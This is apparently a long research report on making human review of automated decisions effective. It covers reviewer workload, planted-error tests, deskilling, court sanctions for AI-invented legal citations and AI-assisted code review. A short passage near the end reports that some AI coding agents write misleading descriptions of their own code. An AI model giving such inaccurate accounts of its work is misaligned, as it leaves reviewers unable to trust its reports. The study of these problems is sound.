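The Dutch draft acknowledges that the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

The comparison in the table is still easy to make. In the earlier worked example, reviewing every output would leave less than half the time a careful check of each one takes. The organisation could not call that enough time without evidence that the shorter check works.

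Minimum quotas undermine the attention that caps on reviewers' workload protect. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

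#### Information

A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can't notice what is missing from it. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that draws the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. In another example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a human reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The reviewer needs to know about the appointment and have a way to act on it, which a screen with only "yes" and "no" options may not provide.

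The checklist's advice to display confidence scores conflicts with Talbert's advice to hide them at first. The Dutch draft suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. An organisation that did this could follow both pieces of advice by showing the score afterwards.

#### Power to overrule

Advisers in Polish employment offices had the right to overrule an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. They rarely did so. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

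Reviewers who rarely override a system may still have the power to do so. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. They may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. The Dutch draft treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

Even a reviewer with time, information and authority may not want to overrule the system. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A claims handler who knows that refusals save the insurer money can meet every condition in the table and still let bad refusals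 through.

#### Proving that the review took place

The Dutch tax office says that it has human review but can't show what the review consists of. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that the office was using more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. The office said that a human intervened in more than three quarters of them, that nobody did in almost 15 percent, and that it did not know about the rest.

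The authority did not consider the first figure sufficient. It told the tax office (Belastingdienst) to assess whether the intervention was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. In its response, the office listed the authority's concern that meaningful intervention was sometimes missing, or that the office could not yet demonstrate it. Selections without legal or similarly serious consequences do not need human intervention, but the office had to be able to say which selections do.

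In *Human review*, the British regulator ICO expects organisations to log what the reviewer did to challenge or override a decision, and what the reviewer considered in reaching the final one. A log of approvals alone would omit what the reviewer considered.

### How courts punish unchecked filings

US federal courts have punished lawyers for invented citations under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It requires a lawyer who presents a filing, whether a trainee or a chatbot drafted it, to certify after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

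In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper, but that lawyers remained responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

Penalties have since become heavier. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and none of the three had checked them. The judge did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because she found it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct.

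The English High Court took a less forgiving view of firms' policies that June in *Ayinde*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and noted that judges could go as far as starting contempt proceedings or referring lawyers to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms would have to take practical measures. In future cases, the court would ask whether they had done so. A manual and a training record like Sullivan & Cromwell's would only partly answer that question.

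This kind of enforcement depends on someone noticing the error. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check each other's citations, and a public database of judgments lets them do it in minutes. But when an algorithm puts a jobseeker in the wrong category, there is no opposing party to check the result, and the jobseeker may not know that an algorithm was used.

### What a rising case count can show

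Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed a little over 100 cases in late May 2025 and more than 500 by early November, and it has grown since. This growth could suggest that sanctions do not work. The Alabama judge reasoned similarly, writing that if fines and embarrassment were effective, there would not be so many cases to cite.

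The count can't support that conclusion alone, because it combines three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

Suppose lawyers make 10,000 filings with AI help in one year, 2 percent contain an invented citation, and courts record half of those. The database gains 100 cases. Two years later, lawyers make 40,000 such filings and only 1 percent contain an invented citation, but courts are more alert and record three quarters of them. The database gains 300 cases. The count has tripled even though the error rate has halved. The count could also stay flat while the error rate rose, if judges grew tired of writing about the problem.

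The count shows that sanctions have not stopped the practice, and it gives a minimum for how often it happens. To learn whether sanctions reduce it, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings from each quarter, check every citation, and estimate how many of the filings were written with AI. Comparing courts that raised their penalties with courts that did not would be better still. It would also help to separate lawyers from people who represent themselves, because the latter make up a large part of the database, have no law licence to lose, and have probably never read a sanctions ruling.

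### Whether the law should rely on reviewers at all

Courts punish lawyers for failing to do a check they could have done. A legal requirement to check is harder to justify when people may be unable to do what it asks. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty simply restricted decisions made "solely" by machine. Others required more, such as the Washington State law that allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

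Green argues that all these policies assume people can oversee an algorithm's decisions, while most of the research suggests they cannot do this reliably. Requiring human oversight also lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial tool that it might otherwise have had to defend, because a human will supposedly catch the mistakes. When the human misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior employee.

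Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after it justified in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and gave evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the algorithm was used. If the tool is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions misled most people, but fewer were misled when they had to think first. How well people oversee a machine therefore depends partly on how the check is designed. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee machines, and strengthens the case for demanding evidence about each particular check.

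American legislators have kept writing the kind of rule that Green criticises. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds bills that call for "oversight", "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". It puts Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice decisions in the simplest category. State laws that require a physician to review insurance refusals similarly depend on the reviewer to catch mistakes.

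Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite Green and share much of his diagnosis, including that regulators often add humans carelessly, in ways that set them up to fail. They call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they expect a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both. The combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, as when the person slows the machine down but it still runs too fast to leave them time to think.

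They propose regulating the whole system of people and machines, including the technology, the reviewers' working conditions and the organisation around them. They also want lawmakers to state what the human is for, which may be to correct errors, explain a decision, slow the process down, take responsibility, or treat someone with dignity. This is a partial answer to Green, because a benefits officer who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if she catches few of the algorithm's mistakes. But his objection still applies if her role is to take responsibility for decisions she can't influence.

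Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether a given decision should go to a human or an algorithm, so an agency could follow their approach and still review a tool well that it should never have bought. Green's test addresses whether to use an algorithm at all, and an agency could apply it before turning to their approach. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until someone has fixed it, which is close to Green's position.

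The American rules on cervical smears are a good example of regulating the whole system, since they cover workload and rescreening as well as the individual screener. If regulators had also demanded the kind of evidence Green proposes before making rescreening compulsory, they might have discovered how little it catches.

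## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and keep the skill to do so

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An organisation can gather that evidence with a second-level check, using planted errors, repeat reviews of real outputs, and the logs its review software already keeps. People can game all of these methods, and each misses something that another can detect.

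### Planting known errors

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether its reviewers would notice a wrongful refusal. It could test them with seeded errors:

1. Choose errors that the tool has really made, such as applying last year's policy terms.
2. Take decisions that an expert has already verified and put one such error into each. Keep some other verified decisions as they are, to serve as clean cases.
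3. Mix both into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where or when.
4. Count a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted error. Also count the clean cases that the reviewer sends back.
5. Have the software withdraw every planted case before release, caught or not, and then show the reviewer the answer.

The clean cases matter because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection.

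Small tests give very imprecise results. Say the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 70 percent. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share found (0.7), *n* is the number of planted errors (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The range runs from about 48 to 85 percent, so the reviewers may be missing half of the errors or only one in seven. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 50 percent would score 14 or better about 6 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would score 14 or worse about 20 percent of the time. The test can't separate adequate review from poor review, but it can identify a very bad reviewer, since a score of 4 out of 20 puts the top of the range at about 42 percent.

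If the reviewers found 140 of 200 seeded cases, the range would narrow to between 63 and 76 percent. The team in the earlier worked example makes 160 careful checks a day. If 2 percent of those were seeded cases, the team would reach 200 in about three months, while a single reviewer would need about a year. The organisation could therefore judge the team's performance much sooner than each member's.

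Reviewers can warn each other when they spot a planted error, and managers can make the test too easy by planting obvious ones. To prevent this cheating, someone outside the team should choose the errors and keep the list.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, an auditor can independently check a random sample of approved outputs.

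This takes far more work to find each missed error. The worked-example team finds 9.6 errors a day and approves about 150 outputs, of which 2.4 are wrong. An auditor would have to recheck about 63 approved outputs, which is more than nine hours' work, to find one missed error.

The auditor may also miss an error that the reviewers missed, as happened with the rescreening of smear slides. If reviewers find 80 of 100 errors and the auditor finds 30 percent of the other 20, the reviewers appear to have caught 80 out of 86, or 93 percent. Planting a few errors in the auditor's sample would show roughly what share of errors the auditor misses.

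Reviewers can't easily prepare for an audit if nobody knows which outputs the auditor will check. The audit can still fail if the auditor goes easy on colleagues or lets a manager choose the outputs.

### Reading the logs

Logs cover every item and take almost no extra work, but they show only what reviewers did on screen.

| Log measure | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation | How people can game it |
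|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the evidence | The item was simple, or the reviewer read it elsewhere | Leave the item open and do something else |
| Silent approvals | Long runs of approvals without a comment | There was nothing to say | Type "looks good" every time |
| Rate of overruling the machine | Almost no overrules | The machine is nearly always right | Overrule it on trivial points |

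The overrule rate is the easiest of these to misread. If reviewers never reject a correct output, then

overrule rate = machine's error rate × reviewer's detection rate.

If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time and its reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, the reviewer overrules 0.8 percent of outputs. The log would show the same overrule rate for a machine that is wrong 4 percent of the time and a reviewer who catches only 20 percent of the errors, even though this second pair releases 16 times as many errors.

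Managers learn more from changes over time. If the overrule rate halves in the month after a deadline is brought forward, and the tool and the work have stayed the same, the reviewers have probably become less careful. A rise in silent approvals, which researchers have measured in software teams, may also mean that reviewers are less careful. Managers can use such patterns to decide whose work to re-review first. A KPMG partner writing in Business Today (2026) recommends using data on how often reviewers intervene to find where they need support, not to punish them. That would also give reviewers less reason to manipulate the figures.

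### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security uses seeding on a large scale. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and the system then reveals that the threat was fictional. Many countries require TIP (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Real threats are so rare that screeners would get almost no feedback on how well they detect them without TIP. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they go back to screening.

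The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar rule. Managers must review TIP results every month and send low scorers for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The TSA also uses the results to maintain its image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots and reassess one that screeners often miss, in case it is unrealistically hard. An organisation has to be careful about removing seeds that people often miss, because doing so raises their scores without improving their work.

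The audit found that testing had lapsed at some airports. Some had installed new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with TIP, so the TSA had switched the test off on those machines for an extended period. Others had older machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff did not submit the results by hand. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no TIP data at all. Someone has to notice when the test stops working, as with Bainbridge's alarms, but the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

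The TSA also ran covert tests, in which local role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from one of these programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent validation tests.

### Why people miss rare errors

Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a simulated baggage search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), which lists similar results for mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Trained radiologists and airport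 screeners show the effect too. Real targets can be even rarer than in the experiment, and in North American breast screening, about three or four women in a thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) explains. A more accurate tool may therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors, because they see errors less often.

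Most attempts to correct the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a delay before people could answer. Forced pauses helped in the meal experiment, where the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, but the failure of that delay suggests they may help less when errors are rare.

Becker and colleagues tried seeding instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, with 12 items on each screen. Every student did one ordinary block of 250 screens without feedback, and 10 percent of those screens contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 extra screens with feedback. For about half of the students, all 50 extra screens contained a T and were scattered at random among the ordinary ones. The other students got the extra screens in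 a single batch halfway through the block, and half of those screens contained a T. After each extra screen, a message told the student whether a T had been present, and a red circle marked any T.

Students found significantly more of the ordinary targets when either kind of extra screen was present, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. They also searched slightly longer before deciding there was no T, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

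Later experiments showed that the benefit is narrow. When students looked for both a T and an O, the extra screens helped more with whichever letter appeared on them more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more towards shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the screen. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it. If people who read documents behave similarly, lawyers at a firm that plants only invented cases will become good at spotting invented cases but may be no better at noticing a real case that does not support the argument.

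These experiments also used many planted targets, about one screen in six. At that rate, seeded cases would take up a sixth of a reviewer's time. A smaller share can still change what reviewers expect. If one output in 100 is wrong, adding four seeded cases to every 100 outputs means the reviewer sees an error about every 20 items. Nobody has shown that this rate is enough to help.

Other results on seeding are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that when Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. Seeding is easier to justify as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

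### Why seeded errors can flatter reviewers

The fake threats shown to airport screeners do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The average detection rate on TIP there was 88 percent. The screeners judged that 34 percent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

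The problem was worst when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray. The screeners faulted 65 percent of those images, compared with 8 percent of bag images. If screeners can recognise a planted threat by its flaws, a high score partly reflects their skill at spotting fakes. They may start to look for the flaws instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think TIP serves its purpose, since the screeners accepted two thirds of the images as realistic.

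Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, even when the planted errors look realistic. People tend to plant errors they know how to recognise, while the errors that get past a review are disproportionately ones that nobody there recognises. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, so their scores may not hold after the organisation stops doing it.

*Individual differences* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, while the TIP results at the European airport would suggest 12 percent. The gap is a reason not to treat a TIP score as the chance of stopping a real weapon. It doesn't measure how much TIP overstates detection, because the two figures come from different places and different tests.

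An organisation can use re-reviews to check whether its seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. If the team in the worked example finds 80 percent of seeded errors and 9.6 real errors a day, it should be missing about 2.4 real errors a day, or 1.6 percent of the outputs it approves. If a re-review instead finds that 4 percent of approved outputs are wrong, the team is missing about six errors a day and catching only about 62 percent of real errors. The next set of seeds should include errors like those the re-review found.

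### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Testing reviewers with their usual tools doesn't show how well they would do without those tools, which matters if they have to take over when an automated checker fails. Gan and Gan's September 2026 paper models how the ability to review without tools can decline.

The model measures how well a team separates faulty outputs from sound ones with an index called d′ (d-prime):

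d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A team that is only guessing has a d′ of zero. The square of d′ is the sum of three amounts of evidence:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

Skill fades unless people practise or train, and both cost money. The organisation weighs that cost against the harm from missed errors when deciding how much to spend. Gan and Gan give three such organisations checkers of different quality and let each run for a long time without an outage.

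| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected, start of outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These detection rates come from a model with invented parameters, not from observations of a real organisation. A "period" in the model has no fixed length.

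The mechanism is diminishing returns. The organisation with the weakest checker maintains 5.12 units of human skill, and one more unit would raise its detection rate by about 3.4 percentage points while the checker works. If the organisation with the best checker had the same 5.12 units, one more would add only about 0.04 points. Because the extra skill hardly matters while the checker works, this organisation cuts back to 0.48 units, which is nearly all it has left to catch errors when the checker fails.

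Skill declines here even though the managers foresee the loss and bear all the harm from every missed error. An organisation that bears only part of the harm, as an insurer does with wrongful refusals, would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bore 30 percent of the harm would detect 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50 percent for one that bore all of it.

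The better checker is still worth having, because averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. A yearly average would not show this, nor would any test that left the checker switched on.

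A plan to retrain people once the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to help, then

skill needed at the start = minimum skill required ÷ q^(L − 1).

When people lose 10 percent of their skill per period and training takes four periods, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³). It needs less if it can delay work until help arrives, or if reviewers send back more borderline cases. In the model, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent raises the most exposed organisation's detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

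The result depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, and improving them need not lead an organisation to keep less skill. Gan and Gan also write that existing evidence does not isolate their mechanism. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it.

### What happened to doctors who used AI in colonoscopies

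The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. At four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). It gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

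So the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to a loss of skill. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so the patients, the season or the doctors' effort may have differed between the two periods.

The study prompted letters to the journal. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They considered this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They proposed auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

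A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was significant. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

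The Polish study measured doctors' unaided performance while they still used AI in other examinations, and the Norwegian study measured it after doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In Gan and Gan's model, too, detection recovers once people have to work without the checker, so an average over a hundred examinations could hide poor detection in the first week. The trial also can't rule out a moderate decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher.

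A Japanese study came closer to the Polish design, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that unaided detection held up without evidence of deskilling, though it also urges caution. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved with experience over the study's three years, which could mask a loss of skill. A decline in unaided detection therefore remains plausible but unproven. An organisation that depends on people to take over should test its reviewers without the tool instead of assuming either result.

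### Minimum practice as a remedy

Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to keep practising, rather than letting each employer decide whether practice is worth the cost. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

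Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand better than total flying experience did. But that study was observational too, and a practice rule can count the wrong thing. A count of landings, for example, doesn't show how much of each flight the pilot flew by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

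Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adapt the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of checking without the tool, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The test should include plenty of clean cases, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from those cases, and adding more can make the estimate much more precise.

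Practising without the tool could take little time for the four reviewers in the worked example. Suppose each does ten checks a month without it, and these take 18 minutes each instead of 9. This adds six hours a month across the team, a little over 1 percent of its reviewing time. Reviewers could practise on copies of finished cases, or the tool could check their work before release, so that nobody receives a worse decision because of the exercise. Some of the ten cases could contain seeded errors, which would combine the practice with the test. Nobody knows whether ten a month is enough, so the team should start there and raise the number if reviewers begin to catch a smaller share of errors without the tool.

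## Speed targets in software companies and AI laboratories

Software teams log every proposed change and every approval, so researchers can follow human review month by month after managers demand more output.

### An order to double output

The most detailed account is by He and colleagues, who followed the company that ordered its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

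Output barely changed when the target was first set. It rose by about 12 percent when each developer began using AI tools, and kept rising as they used the tools more. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more changes to read, and longer ones.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had done the same number of reviews as before, the share of changes with a human review would have fallen from 89 percent to about 43 percent (89 × 1.5 ÷ 3.1). It fell only to 68 percent because each reviewer got through more changes, mostly by approving them without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The share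 of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Because the total tripled, the counts tell a different story from the percentages. Applying the shares to the growth in volume gives these rough figures:

| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
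| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while human reviews more than doubled and reviews with comments also increased. A manager who counted only human reviews would not have seen the rise in unreviewed changes.

AI-authored changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues doubt that rework explains the delay.

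Before the surge, nine in ten changes that got a written human review were finished within 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all the company's changes, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026 because fewer changes got a written human review.

### Whether quality suffered

If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors, such a large drop in human review should have let more of them through. He and his colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and the merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers treat as roughly flat.

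The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored code soon after merging it. In the seven days after such a merge, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. Supporters of replacing part of human review with automation can fairly cite these results, since the company dropped a lot of review and nothing obvious broke.

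These measures capture only some kinds of damage. They exclude outages and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. An engineer who finds a fault in two-month-old code may well patch it instead of reversing the original change, and that patch would look like ordinary work. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests, but without the company's issue tracker the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The merge rate is a particularly poor guide because a company that makes approval easier will keep approving pull requests.

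He and his colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out a gradual one. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI coding, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. The researchers ask for replications at other companies. Until those exist, one firm's flat reversal rate is weak evidence for cutting human review elsewhere.

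### The case for automated review

A better argument for automation would show that machines find the bugs people would have found. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

The researchers collected 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source repositories, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge and missed the rest. AI reviewers were given each change in its original form, without being told that it contained a bug, and got credit if the bug was among their five most serious comments. The best AI reviewer found 71.9 percent of the bugs, up from 47.7 percent five months earlier.

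It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of the ones they had missed. These two rates allow a rough comparison. If human reviewers catch a share *h* of all bugs, then

caught by AI alone = 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)

caught by a person and AI together = *h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)

| Human reviewers alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
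| 70% | 75% | 89% |
| 90% | 78% | 96% |

On these figures, AI alone beats any human team that finds less than about 76 percent of bugs. An overloaded team that approves half its changes without comment may be well below that. So the case for replacing bad human review with AI is serious and has been getting stronger quickly.

It rests on generous assumptions, though. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't penalise an AI reviewer for wrong or trivial comments that an engineer would have to deal with. Yang and colleagues also ran 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. More of the bugs there could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project. If both rates in the formula fell by 25 percentage points, AI alone would beat only human teams that find less than about 46 percent of bugs.

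AI reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes, and some of them relied on misleading descriptions of the code. This is a problem for a lights-off factory, where the agent that writes the code usually writes the description too. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in reviews.

The last column of the table may be the most optimistic, because it depends on people reviewing as carefully after an automated review as they did without one. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

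Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on its own past failures. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is well below the 64 percent that the best AI reviewer caught in the open-source test, which used bugs that people had missed. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Catching a third of these bugs would still be valuable as an addition to human review, though it would be a poor result if the AI were the only reviewer.

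### How often nobody reads an agent's code

Outside that company, most evidence on whether people review AI-written code comes from public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The studies disagree, largely because they count different things.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61 percent. Recorded reviews were most often by another AI, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

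But agents are most active in projects where few changes get reviewed anyway. When the researchers looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, the difference in review rates nearly disappeared. From their counts, a person took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. However, about 26 percent of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with 2 percent of comments on human work. A company that counts every human comment as a review would count these instructions too.

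The trend over time also depends on definitions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 percent, about the same as for human-written changes. People seem to have trusted agents too readily at first and then started checking them. The opposite happened at the company with the doubling target. The trend also seems to conflict with *Habituation at the Gate*, which found that individual reviewers wrote less as they gained experience.

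For 40 percent of the agents' changes in the same data, though, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it. Agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code under a rule that treats that developer as the author, and more under one that treats the developer as a reviewer.

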